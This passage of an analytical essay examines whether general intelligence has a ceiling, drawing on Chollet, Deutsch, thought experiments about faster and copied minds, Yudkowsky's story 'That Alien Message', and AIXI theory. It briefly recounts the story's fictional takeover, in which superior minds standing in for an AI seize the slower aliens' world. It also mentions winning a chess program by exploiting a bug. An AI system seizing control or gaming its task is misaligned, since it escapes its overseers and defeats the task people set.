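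Towell's second argument is stronger. People can keep only about seven items in mind at once, and he says a notebook doesn't fix this, because it can store five hundred variables but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time. Some patterns only appear when everything is considered together. For example, a lamp might light only when an odd number of twenty switches are up. If the switches are set at random, someone who looks at any nineteen learns nothing about the lamp, because the twentieth could change the answer. Someone who compared seven switches at a time could fill notebooks without finding any connection to the lamp.

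Once somebody guesses the rule, though, a child can apply it by counting. Here a small working memory makes the rule hard to discover but not to apply. People can also write a program to search for it, which partly supports Chollet's point.

Towell's real example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. Researchers had tried for decades to solve the problem with computers, without success. Towell says AlphaFold succeeded because it could consider all the interactions in the chain together. AlphaFold is good evidence of headroom in performance, but weaker evidence when judged by Chollet's ratio, because it learned from well over a hundred thousand protein structures that people had already worked out in laboratories. Chollet would count that experience against it, and he could call the program one of our outside tools.

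Towell also grants Chollet evidence that is now out of date. He says people score about 85% on Chollet's reasoning test and AI systems score significantly lower. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. So nobody can now use low AI scores on that version as a sign that people are close to the top. The score doesn't refute Chollet's claim, though, because it measures skill without adjusting for what the model had already learned.

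### Whether people lack only speed and memory

The physicist David Deutsch takes a different route to the view that nothing lies far beyond us. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be understood. Part of his case rests on universality, the property that one general-purpose computer can run any program another can, given enough time and memory. That part has three premises:

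1. Thinking is a kind of computation, so some program could do whatever a mind does.
2. Any general-purpose computer can run that program, given enough time and memory.
3. A person with a pencil and enough paper can work as a general-purpose computer by following a program's steps.

If all three are true, a person could carry out the thinking of any mind, however advanced. The advanced mind would differ from us only in speed and memory, and we can add to both with computers.

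In a post for the Foresight Institute, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Hall replaces the instructions with a superintelligence's program, which the person runs by looking things up on cards. He says that the intelligence needed to follow the cards is, in one sense, equal in power to any other, but guesses that the room would run a quadrillion times too slowly.

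At that rate, one second of the superintelligence's thought takes the person about 32 million years. If the person had started at the Big Bang, they would by now have worked through about seven minutes of it. So a task that a person could do in principle may be one that no person ever does. Kelly likewise objects that universality holds only if we ignore limits on time and memory. When a task must be done within an hour, or within a human lifetime, the three premises put no limit on how far a faster mind could outperform us.

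Hall then asks whether better programming could keep making the room more intelligent if the person never turned the cards any faster. He thinks it couldn't, because the room would then eventually keep up with ordinary conversation, which he calls clearly impossible. He concludes that there must be an upper bound on intelligence per operation. This is reasonable, since even with a perfect method of multiplication, the clerk with the pencil would still have to write down the answer. Hall doesn't say how high the bound is.

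Another objection is that running a program isn't the same as understanding it. The person in Searle's Chinese room produces good Chinese without understanding it, so someone could work through an alien's physics on paper without understanding that either. The three premises alone therefore don't show that people can understand everything. A defender of Deutsch who posts as alanf agrees that being a universal explainer takes more than being a universal computer. But he argues that if we learn to write programs that think, speed and memory won't limit our understanding, and he asks what else could.

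One possible limit on a mind is the range of concepts it can form. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that a mind can be "cognitively closed" to a subject, meaning that it can never form the concepts needed to understand it. He thought the link between brain and consciousness might be closed to us. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly separates problems, which we may solve, from mysteries, which are beyond our kind of mind. He points out that rats can learn many mazes, but not one in which they must turn right at every prime-numbered junction, however long they spend in it.

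The astronomer Martin Rees thinks some aliens may understand things that we can't, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics, because their brains have suitable hardware and ours don't. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch replied that such hardware could only be a computer. If so, any other general-purpose computer could do the same work.

This answers the point about hardware, but not McGinn's point about concepts. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but someone has to supply the program. People have to come up with their own explanations, which depends on how they look for ideas as well as on what their brains could run. Deutsch thinks people crossed a threshold that apes didn't, after which no explanation was out of reach. Our understanding of quantum mechanics is some evidence for his view, since nothing in our ancestors' lives required it. The opposite view is harder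 to support with examples, because nobody can describe a concept that people are unable to form. We know there are concepts that rats can't form, but we don't know whether the same is true of people.

If Deutsch is right, other minds could surpass ours only in speed and memory, though they could still surpass ours enormously. If McGinn and Chomsky are right, there are also tasks on which people would score zero however long they worked. For many purposes the difference is small, because someone who lives to eighty can't learn an idea that takes three hundred years to learn, even if human minds could in principle understand it.

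### Measuring minds in experts and years

In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed measuring AI systems against human work. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at tasks like answering a short question, and a one-month AGI at tasks more like a small research project. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats *n* experts working together for time *t*, so a (one-year, eight-billion)-AGI would beat all of humanity cooperating for a year.

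*From AGI to ASI* likewise measures a system against tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with 2010 technology. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of expert work on one problem. This comparison doesn't require an IQ scale or a judgment about whether the system is ten or a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

Multiplying people by years, however, hides the difference between a large team and a long time. A system might beat a hundred experts who have one day but lose to one expert who has a year, because some ideas only come after months on one problem. Another system might beat the single expert but lose to the hundred on jobs such as checking ten thousand documents by evening. Neither system is ahead overall. A system that can beat a larger team that also has more time is normally ahead of both, so the yardstick behaves like dominance, ordering some pairs of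 systems clearly but not others.

It also needs a list of tasks, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel could fairly ask who chooses them. The list has to leave out tasks that people already do perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that nobody can do better than chance, such as predicting a fair coin toss, because no system could beat even one expert at them.

A scale that compares a system with groups of experts working for a given time has no fixed top, because we can always imagine more experts or more time. But extra experts eventually stop helping. If a thousand experts can get no further than a hundred on some problem, two systems that both beat the hundred may look equal even when one is far better. To tell them apart, we would have to compare them with each other or with the best performance the problem allows.

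## Thought experiments about faster, larger and better minds

Nobody has met a mind far more intelligent than a person's, so people who write about such minds often rely on thought experiments. A careful one can put a lower bound on the ceiling of general intelligence. The writer starts with a mind known to be possible, changes one thing about it, and works out what the changed mind could do. If the change is also possible, the ceiling is at least that high.

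Suppose one translator finishes ten pages a day, and two translators working on separate chapters finish twenty. Only the number of translators has changed, while their skill, their dictionaries and the length of the day have stayed the same. If we had also given them better dictionaries, we couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the extra translator. Thought experiments should therefore make clear what changes and what stays fixed, but some of the best-known ones about superintelligence don't.

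### A year in under nine hours

A year has about 8,766 hours, so a mind running a thousand times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in just under nine hours. At a million times human speed, it would need about 32 seconds.

The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof in 1993. At a thousand times the speed, seven years of work would take 61 hours. We know that a mind like Wiles's is possible, so if one could run that fast, the lower bound on what it could do in 61 hours is whatever Wiles could have done in seven years with the mathematics of 1986. That may not include proving the theorem, because Wiles read papers that other mathematicians published during those seven years, and a fast copy of him that started in 1986 would have finished without reading any of them.

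Anything the fast mind has to wait for would seem very slow. At a thousand times human speed, a week-long experiment would feel like 19 years. At a million times, a colleague's one-second delay in replying would feel like more than eleven days, and a bacterium that divides every twenty minutes would seem to take 38 years. So speed raises the lower bound most on tasks that require little waiting for the outside world, such as writing a program or analysing data already collected.

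In his 1993 essay, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. At a million times normal speed, that would take under nine hours, and most people would still expect no insight. Hutter remarks that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without being faster. More speed lets a mind finish sooner what it would have finished eventually, but a dog would never finish a geometry proof at any speed.

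If Deutsch is right that people can understand anything that can be understood, we differ from dogs in this respect. We can't tell from the example of the dog whether he is right. Either way, a sped-up person gives us a lower bound, because they could do whatever a person can do with more time. But nobody knows what a person could do with a thousand years, because nobody has lived that long. Human memory may not hold a thousand years of work, and giving the person a better memory would be a second change, which we would have to state.

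### Watching a fast world from inside and outside

Hutter also considers how a speed-up would look to different observers. He imagines a virtual world on a computer, populated by simulated people. If engineers speed up the whole simulation, its inhabitants notice nothing unless they can see our world, because they otherwise have no outside clock. If they can see it, we appear to them slower "but not dumber".

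People outside could record the simulation and replay it in slow motion. If it ran at a thousand times normal speed, an hour of recording would take about six weeks to watch, so the observers would fall further and further behind. Eventually events would happen too fast for their equipment, and they could measure only crude averages. Hutter adds that the inhabitants would want to compress their data to save memory, and that perfectly compressed data look exactly like random noise, so a very intelligent society might look like noise from outside.

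Playing a recording of the inhabitants in slow motion might help distinguish faster thinking from better thinking. If observers can follow it, the inhabitants may only have been thinking faster. Hutter expects this to work if intelligence has an upper bound and people are not too far below it, which he doubts. If observers can't follow it, the result is harder to interpret. A Roman engineer watching a slow-motion film of someone using a bank's website would also be lost, because he lacked two thousand years of background knowledge and not because he was less intelligent.

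### A thousand copies of one researcher

We can instead keep the speed of thought normal and change the number of minds. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. Most fit fairly well into Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, though Genewein and colleagues don't sort them that way.

| Advantage | What it allows | Form it adds to |
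|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing | More steps of thought per second, or more lines of thought side by side | Speed or number |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more in mind at once, and memorising large parts of the internet | Quality |
| Independence from hardware | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer | Speed |
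| Exact copying | Duplicating a mind along with everything it has learned | Number |
| Sharing experience | Passing records, or even the learning itself, from one copy to the others | Number and quality |

Copying matters because each excellent human scientist has to be educated from scratch, which might take 25 years, while a digital scientist needs training only once. Bloom found an eighteenfold rise in the effort going into chip research. Genewein and colleagues reply that someone could run about twenty times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

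A thousand copies of a mind can do at least what a thousand equally good people with the same training could do. How much faster they would finish a project than one copy would depends on the job. Suppose a project needs a thousand days of thinking, and a hundred of those days are spent on steps that must be done one after another. A thousand copies could share the other 900 days' work and finish it in under a day, but they would still need the hundred days, so the project would go just under ten times as fast. A million copies would save less than one more day. A single researcher running a thousand times faster would finish the whole project in one day.

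Copies also have to keep one another informed. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. People deal with this by adding layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues think digital organisations could have fewer layers, because a digital chief executive could talk to every employee. That would make communication easier, but if one copy discovers that the whole approach is wrong, the other 999 still have to start again.

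Another problem is that identical minds make identical mistakes. Suppose each of five independent reviewers has a 30% chance of missing an error in a proof. The chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 400 (0.3⁵). If the five are copies that read the proof in exactly the same way, the chance is still 30%. Giving the copies different things to study first could make them think differently. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group of near-identical language models can gain from working together. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to get better as more individuals take part.

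Sharing memories would help, though Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's decisions can teach less than making them. For example, a doctor might give a strong drug only to her sickest patients. A copy who saw the records but not her reasons would notice that patients on the drug die more often, and might conclude that the drug kills them.

Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions of human-level systems, each running many times faster than a person, wouldn't be superintelligence, even if none of them were a genius. This seems right for work that groups can divide, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that includes most research or only a narrow set of problems. Because the example changes speed and number together, we can't use it to tell how much either would achieve alone.

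### "That Alien Message"

Quality is the hardest of the three to vary in a thought experiment. We can say what it means for a mind to be a thousand times faster, but nobody can describe a much better way of thinking in enough detail to work out its results. Yudkowsky avoided this problem in his 2008 short story "That Alien Message" by making the superior minds a great many clever people with a lot of time.

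The story takes place on an Earth where genetic selection has raised the average IQ to 140. One person in a thousand has Einstein's potential, instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second. Some become 256 times brighter and others 256 times dimmer, and someone has timed the changes so that the light reaches Earth in order. People record each brightening or dimming as one bit in a string.

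Researchers soon notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 and that the message starts roughly repeating itself after about five hours. They infer that they are looking at a grid with 512 groups in each row. After a month and a half the stars stop, having sent about half a megabyte, less than many photographs. The researchers then have ten years to study it. They are left with two explanations, that the grid is a flat view of objects in five-dimensional space or that it encodes a simple computer-like process. To avoid fooling themselves, they show fresh students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

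A second grid fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and rules out the main versions of the other theory. Ten years later, the physicists learn about acceleration from a third grid and revise their equations. By the fifth, they can predict almost exactly what they will see. The grids turn out to be frames of a video, sent by beings who live very slowly and aren't especially bright. People eventually work out the senders' psychology, get access to their internet, and take control of their world.

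The people in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us. By the end, half a billion years of human thought fit into three of the aliens' days, which makes the people about 60 billion times as fast. Yudkowsky argues that the limit on what a mind can infer from data may be far above anything we'd consider normal. On average, one more bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. If a billion explanations are equally likely, a mind at that limit needs 30 bits to find the right one. A mind that rules out a quarter with each bit needs 73, and one that rules out 1% needs over two thousand. So there is a limit, but the room for improvement below it depends on how much of the information in their data people waste, which the story doesn't show.

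The physicists succeed because Yudkowsky decided that they would. Readers of the forum LessWrong tried something similar for real. *Contest* gave them a file, presented as if aliens had sent it, and two weeks to work out the program that produced it. One reader noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier number, then found rules linking each number to its neighbours. The group finished in two days. Another reader was disappointed that the file stored its numbers in a standard format, which programmers on Earth would naturally try but real aliens would have no reason to use.

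The follow-up, *Challenge*, used a program of similar length that took nearly ten minutes to run. If each guess took that long to check, a million guesses would take 19 years. Data can therefore have a short explanation that takes a great deal of computation to find. The story avoids this difficulty by giving its physicists decades.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky went further in the same story. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He added that it might guess the theory from one frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

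In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the claim frame by frame. He took it to mean that the mind would work the theory out from the images, not produce the equations by chance. He granted that the mind could learn a lot. One image rules out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two images, marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge, some marks disappear on one side, and new ones appear on the other. From this the mind could infer that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third image would show that the apple is speeding up.

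After that, titotal argues, each frame adds less. The mind could predict almost everything in the twenty-first frame from the first twenty. Counting bits overstates how much the data reveal, since a very detailed photograph taken with the lens cap on contains many bits but shows nothing. Three frames aren't even enough to show that the acceleration is constant, because a curve of constant acceleration can pass through any three positions.

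The frames also fit many theories equally well. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might have some hidden property, like electric charge, that draws them to it. Or things might speed up unless something stops them.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, counts against Newton's theory here. In that theory masses attract each other, yet two apples falling side by side don't appear to. The force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, several billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds, it would move each apple about a nanometre. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, but both distances are too small for a webcam to detect.) To explain the fall by attraction, the mind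 must suppose that something out of view is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. The simpler rule that things near the ground fall with constant acceleration needs no such object.

Even if the mind suspected attraction, it couldn't tell how the force changes with distance, because gravity gets only about three parts in ten million stronger while the apple falls one metre. To measure the pull between two objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed large lead balls, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts. Showing that Einstein's theory is more accurate than Newton's took better evidence still. Astronomers had found a tiny unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and during an eclipse in 1919 they measured how much the sun bends starlight.

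At the end, titotal reveals that both of his example pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, were computer-generated. The software included neither theory of gravity, so a mind that deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about where they came from.

### What the defenders reply

Readers who defended Yudkowsky pointed out that he said only that the mind would consider general relativity, not that it would deduce it. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry decades before Einstein needed it. A mind that had already explored most of mathematics might list every short set of equations that could describe motion, and Einstein's would be among them.

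That is fair, but it makes the claim much weaker. Suppose the mind halves a theory's initial credibility for each extra bit needed to write it down, roughly as in Solomonoff induction. A theory 20 bits longer than its rival then starts about a million times less credible. If the frames fit both theories equally well, that gap remains. General relativity might be on the list of candidate theories but rank below millions of others.

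Some defenders doubt that general relativity is so much longer. Its main equation fits on one line, and it may seem complicated only because people find flat space natural. They add that a law can be short even if simulating it takes a lot of computation, so it doesn't matter that a programmer would never use Einstein's equations to animate an apple. But a mind also has to explain why it sees these particular pixels, which means describing a camera, a planet and an apple. That description may be far longer than any law of physics, so a theory with a slightly longer law but a much simpler description of the camera could be shorter overall.

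The best reply is that a real photograph contains more than a moving apple. Colour fringes from the lens, soft shadows and the way light scatters in the apple's skin all give evidence about light, and a physicist with a good theory of light might get to relativity. The apple's existence is also a clue, because Newton's laws alone can't explain solid matter or living things. But a webcam records only three colour readings per point, and the mind doesn't know what the filters let through, so it can't recover the full spectrum.

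On balance, titotal is right about the apple. When several theories predict exactly the same pictures, no amount of intelligence can use the pictures to choose between them. This puts an upper bound on what anyone could infer from those few frames, but titotal says a real system would have far more evidence. His critique also doesn't refute the story's main point, because a limit on inference can still be far above what people can infer.

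By contrast, Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern AI model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. This illustrates what they call the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts can recombine them but can't form fundamentally new ones.

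This thought experiment changes the text and keeps the type of model the same. People who started with only pre-Newtonian science eventually reached general relativity, but they had telescopes, magnets and more than two centuries of experiments. If the model failed, we wouldn't know whether it was unable to form new concepts or only lacked a laboratory. To find out, we'd have to give it a laboratory too. Even then, a failure would be evidence about one kind of AI and wouldn't put an upper bound on every possible mind.

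### Why a better mind's plans are hard to predict

If you could predict every move of the best chess program, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. So a weaker player can't predict them all, but can still be confident that the program will win. AI theorists call this Vingean uncertainty, after Vinge, who as a novelist faced the problem of inventing characters smarter than himself.

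The best plan we can think of therefore gives only a lower bound on what a more capable mind could do, since that mind could use our plan or find a better one. For the nine compounds, we could prove that no plan guarantees an answer in fewer than four experiments, but most problems have no such proof.

In Yudkowsky's story, people take over the aliens' world by paying a stranger to mix some vials of proteins, which assemble themselves into tiny machines. Nobody has shown that this plan would work outside the story, so it doesn't give a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

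Someone who cannot predict a plan may still understand it afterwards. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, Davidmanheim asks whether superhuman work would still make sense to us. He thinks people can mostly follow the games of AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself to play, and that a superhuman city planner would have to build cities that residents can find their way around. One reply is that chess endgame databases contain forced wins of fifty moves that no human idea explains, and that are correct only because a computer checked every possibility. Davidmanheim answers that these wins come from exhaustive search rather than greater intelligence, and that such search soon becomes impossible in larger problems such as designing a virus.

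Another reader suggested that someone from the sixteenth century could understand a nuclear bomb if a patient teacher explained it, so perhaps people could learn a superintelligence's inventions in the same way. Davidmanheim objects that this assumes the inventions are of a kind we can understand, which is the point in dispute. Our ability to understand them makes little difference to the ceiling, though, because a cure for ageing would show the same level of performance even if nobody could explain it.

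Theory doesn't remove the uncertainty either, because proving that perfect play is out of reach reveals little about how well a mind could play using shortcuts. Genewein and colleagues suggest that, for many problems, we may only be able to learn how good a shortcut can be by finding it and running it.

### "It would find a way"

Vingean uncertainty is easy to abuse. Someone says that a superintelligence could cure cancer in a week. A biologist objects that the cells take longer than that to grow, and the first person replies that a much smarter mind would find a way we can't imagine. The same reply would work against every other objection, and would defend a cure in an hour equally well, so nothing could ever count against the claim.

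Failing to rule something out doesn't show that a better mind could do it. We can't predict such a mind's plan if one exists, but our ignorance is no evidence that one does. Sometimes we can prove that a task is impossible for any mind. In chess, a player with only a king can't checkmate an opponent who also has only a king, however good the player is, because no legal position with just two kings is checkmate. Similarly, a biologist who argues that a process can't go faster has a strong argument if every possible method must wait for the cells, but a weak one if it rests only on "I can't think of a faster way".

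People sometimes defend the claim by changing the task without saying so. In the discussion with Davidmanheim, someone noted that a player in a real chess program might win by triggering a bug before the opponent has moved a pawn. This is a good solution if the task is to make the program announce a win, but it doesn't count if the task is to win by the rules of chess. A thought experiment can use either task, as long as it uses the same one throughout.

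### A checklist, applied to the falling apple

These five questions reveal most of the problems with these thought experiments. Yudkowsky's webcam claim does badly on nearly all of them, although the story around it does better.

| Question | The webcam claim |
|---|---|
| Do we know that the starting mind is possible? | The story starts from clever people, who are. The claim starts from a superintelligence that nobody has described. |
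| What changes, and by how much? | The story gives people ten years per frame. The claim gives no figure for speed, number or anything else. |
| What stays fixed? | The mind sees three frames, but it isn't clear how much mathematics it already knows. |
| What counts as success? | Having the theory "under consideration" could mean that it is a leading candidate or the millionth on a list. |
| What would show that the claim is wrong? | For titotal's reading, rival theories that fit the same frames. For the weaker reading, it is hard to say. |

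We can repair the claim by using the people in the story. Suppose they have three real frames, ten years to study each, and all the mathematics we know. They would probably predict the apple's position in a fourth frame correctly by assuming constant acceleration. But they couldn't determine from the frames how strongly gravity pulls at the distance of the Moon. If acceleration were the same everywhere, the pull there would be as strong as on the ground, whereas Newton's law makes it about 3,600 times weaker. Nothing in the three frames favours the correct answer, so another ten years of thought wouldn't help.

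## Mathematical models of the most intelligent agent

Three video frames of a falling apple fit many theories of motion, and thought alone can't show which one is true. An agent with only those frames still has to decide how much to trust each theory and what to do next. In the early 2000s, Hutter answered both questions mathematically by defining an agent he called AIXI. He and Legg then defined a measure of intelligence on which no agent can score higher than AIXI.

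### Scoring an agent

The score is defined in terms of an agent, an environment and a reward. The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from everything it has observed so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. For example, a chess opponent is an environment if the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and Legg and Hutter scale rewards so that this total is always between 0 and 1.

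They then add up the agent's results in every environment that a computer program could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the score, and Σ means "add up over all environments μ". K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) applies Occam's razor by halving with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score also stays between 0 and 1.

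This invented example has three environments, whose programs are much shorter than real ones would be. In each, an agent has two buttons and 100 turns. On each turn one button pays 0.01 and the other pays nothing, and the agent sees only whether it got the money. Agent A always presses left. Agent B experiments for a few turns, then follows any pattern that repeats every one or two turns.

| Which button pays | Shortest program | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
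|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left on every turn | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Left and right alternately, starting with left | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Right on prime-numbered turns, left on the others | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Agent A scores 1/4 × 1.00 + 1/8 × 0.50 + 1/32 × 0.75, which is 0.336. Agent B scores 0.387. B does worse than A in two of the three environments, but it does so much better in the second environment that its total is higher.

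### What AIXI does

AIXI treats every environment as a hypothesis and uses the environment's weight, 2^(−K), as its initial credibility. These initial credibilities form Solomonoff's prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. As observations come in, AIXI updates the credibilities by Bayes's rule. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward over all the hypotheses that the observations haven't ruled out, taking later actions into account.

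We can follow the same procedure in the button game. The starting credibilities, rescaled to add up to 1, are 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. Left pays on turn 1 in all three environments, so the agent presses left and learns nothing. On turn 2, left pays only in the first environment, which is still the most credible, so the agent presses left again. If it is paid, it knows it is in the first environment. If not, it rules that environment out, and the credibilities of the other two rise to 4/5 and 1/5. On turn 3 it presses left because that pays in the alternating environment, now the more credible of the two, and the result shows which one it is in. The agent loses no turns in the first environment, one in the second and two in the third. It scores 0.404, the highest score possible for an agent that doesn't know its environment in advance. An agent that did know would score 0.406.

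AIXI gives up reward now only if it expects what it learns to bring in more reward later, and it stops exploring once it is sure enough. It gets no separate bonus for curiosity. Somebody has to choose how much later rewards count, and Genewein and colleagues note that there is no uniquely correct way to weigh the near future against the distant one in tasks without an end.

The intelligence measure Υ is an agent's expected reward averaged over all environments, with each environment weighted by Solomonoff's prior. AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this average, so no agent can score higher.

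"Optimal" therefore means best on average under this prior, and another agent can outperform AIXI in a particular environment. An agent built to follow the prime numbers would earn 1.00 in the third environment, against 0.98 for the agent above, but only 0.75 in the first and 0.27 in the second. Genewein and colleagues expect that a specialised algorithm could beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, though not as the set keeps widening. They add that AIXI begins without any experience, so a fair comparison with a trained language model would first give AIXI all the model's training data.

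The same prior gives an upper bound on how many mistakes a learner needs to make. Suppose an unknown program of K bits produces a string of 0s and 1s, and the learner always predicts the digit whose programs have more total weight. Each mistake rules out programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at 1 or less, so after *m* mistakes at most 2^(−*m*) is left. The true program is never ruled out and its weight is 2^(−K), so *m* can't exceed K. A string with a 1,000-bit program therefore leads to at most 1,000 mistakes, even if it never ends. Averaged over all computable environments, no method of prediction does better than Solomonoff's.

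### Why nobody can run it

To find the shortest program that fits the data, AIXI has to rule out every shorter one. Some of those will still be running, and no general method can tell whether a running program will eventually print the right data or run forever without printing anything. AIXI's calculation therefore never ends, and no computer, however large, can carry it out.

A computer can approximate AIXI by running every program up to a certain length for a limited time, keeping those that reproduce the observations, then raising both limits and repeating the process. More computation brings the approximation closer to AIXI, but each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs. There are about a million programs 20 bits long and about a trillion 40 bits long. Genewein and colleagues call such brute-force methods more interesting in theory than in practice. In 2011, Joel Veness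 and his colleagues built an approximation that needs much less computation, and it learned tic-tac-toe and other small games by playing them.

The theory doesn't say how far below AIXI's score the ceiling is for a given amount of computation.

### Bounded and explosive

Hutter says that, at face value, the existence of a highest score makes an intelligence explosion impossible. Skill at tic-tac-toe or chess has a maximum because nobody can improve on perfect play. The real world is much richer, and he thinks the scale of intelligence there might be unbounded, although intelligence measured by Υ still has a maximum.

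Whether measured intelligence has an upper limit can depend on the scale. Hutter gives perfect play a score of *I* = 1 and then converts every score to 1/(1 − *I*). Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the converted score grows without limit as *I* approaches 1. Both scales rank the players in the same order, but the step from 0.99 to 0.999 is a gain of less than 1% on the first scale and a tenfold rise on the second.

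Both numbers are meaningful. If *I* is the share of games a player doesn't lose, 1/(1 − *I*) is the average number of games per loss. For an automatic landing system, a rise from 99% safe landings to 99.9% means a tenth as many crashes, which would matter more to passengers than the gain of 0.9 percentage points. Hutter finds the original scale, *I*, more plausible for intelligence, because a player who scores 0.001 more seems only slightly more intelligent. He also suggests that among agents close to the top, a tiny lead could decide who survives or gains power, as split seconds decide races, though he admits the analogy is weak.

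Where people stand on the Υ scale would matter more than the choice of units. If we are close to the top, even a machine with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but not incomprehensible, provided its senses and means of acting were about as limited as ours. Hutter doubts that we are that close but doesn't rule it out, because we may misjudge people's goals. For example, someone who turns down free money from a cheat looks foolish until we learn that she will have to deal with him again next week. Nobody can settle the question by calculation, because the score, like AIXI, is incomputable.

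### A score that depends on the programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which theorists call the reference machine. Any general-purpose language can run another's programs through an interpreter, so switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. The change matters little for a mind that only predicts, because by the argument above, a 300-bit interpreter adds at most 300 mistakes.

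The choice of language matters more for a mind that acts than for one that only predicts. Suppose a different language needed 7 bits instead of 3 to describe the alternating environment in the button game, and the descriptions of the other environments stayed the same length. Agent A would then score 0.277 and Agent B 0.274, so Agent A would count as more intelligent despite being less adaptable.

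Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 how badly the choice of programming language can affect AIXI. They described languages in which some of the shortest programs simulate an environment where any departure from a certain routine ends all reward forever. An AIXI that starts with such a prior follows the routine as long as it yields some reward, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the prior. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, quotes their conclusion that this "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI". AIXI still gets the highest score if the score is defined using the same language, but changing the language changes both the score and the agent.

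No agent dominates AIXI across all computable environments, which theorists had also found reassuring, but Leike and Hutter showed that the same is true of every agent. Whenever two agents act differently, some computable environment rewards the first agent's choice for ever and gives the other nothing. Dominance is still useful for comparing agents on the tasks people care about.

I think this undermines AIXI as a description of the perfect mind more than it undermines the idea of a ceiling. A language that makes hell simple and ordinary physics complicated is a strange choice, but nothing in the theory picks out one language as correct. Genewein and colleagues think the choice may matter in practice, and suggest reducing its influence by training systems on as much data from our world as possible.

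### No free lunch

We can't avoid the choice by dropping the weights. If every possible order of payments in the button game were equally likely, AIXI would expect 50 payments, the same as any other agent. This follows from the No Free Lunch theorem that Towell used, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. AIXI's advantage comes entirely from the assumption that simple patterns are more common.

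That assumption has some support. Legg and Hutter's score covers infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity, so any usable weighting has to give almost no weight to nearly all of the very complicated ones. The regular laws of our world also support the assumption.

Bennett blames the trouble with languages on "computational dualism", the habit of treating software as a mind separate from the hardware running it. How well a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, so in his view a claim about the program alone is subjective. He starts again by describing a task without any program, as a set of situations and the correct responses to each. Learning then means finding a rule that gives the correct responses in the examples seen so far and in new ones.

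AIXI favours the shortest rule, whereas Bennett favours the "weakest", the one that rules out the fewest possibilities while still fitting the examples. Suppose somebody has eaten red berries from the bush by the gate without falling ill. "Red berries are safe" is weaker in his sense than "red berries from the bush by the gate are safe". If it is correct, it will also work for more of the tasks these examples could belong to. An agent would reach his upper bound if it always picked the weakest correct rule and had the best possible vocabulary for stating it. No physical system can do so, because the vocabulary would be too large to build or search.

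Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than others have predicted. I don't see how "more limited" follows, because his bound isn't a number and he doesn't place people or machines in relation to it. He also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, on the grounds that anything else would mean the environment had preferences. But the number of tasks depends on the vocabulary we use to tell them apart, so this assumption reintroduces a choice much like the choice of language.

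### An agent outside its own world

All of AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs, but no computer can run AIXI itself. It therefore has no correct hypothesis about any world that contains it or another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that Alexander Meulemans and his colleagues dealt with both problems in 2025 by extending the theory to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about other agents of the same kind.

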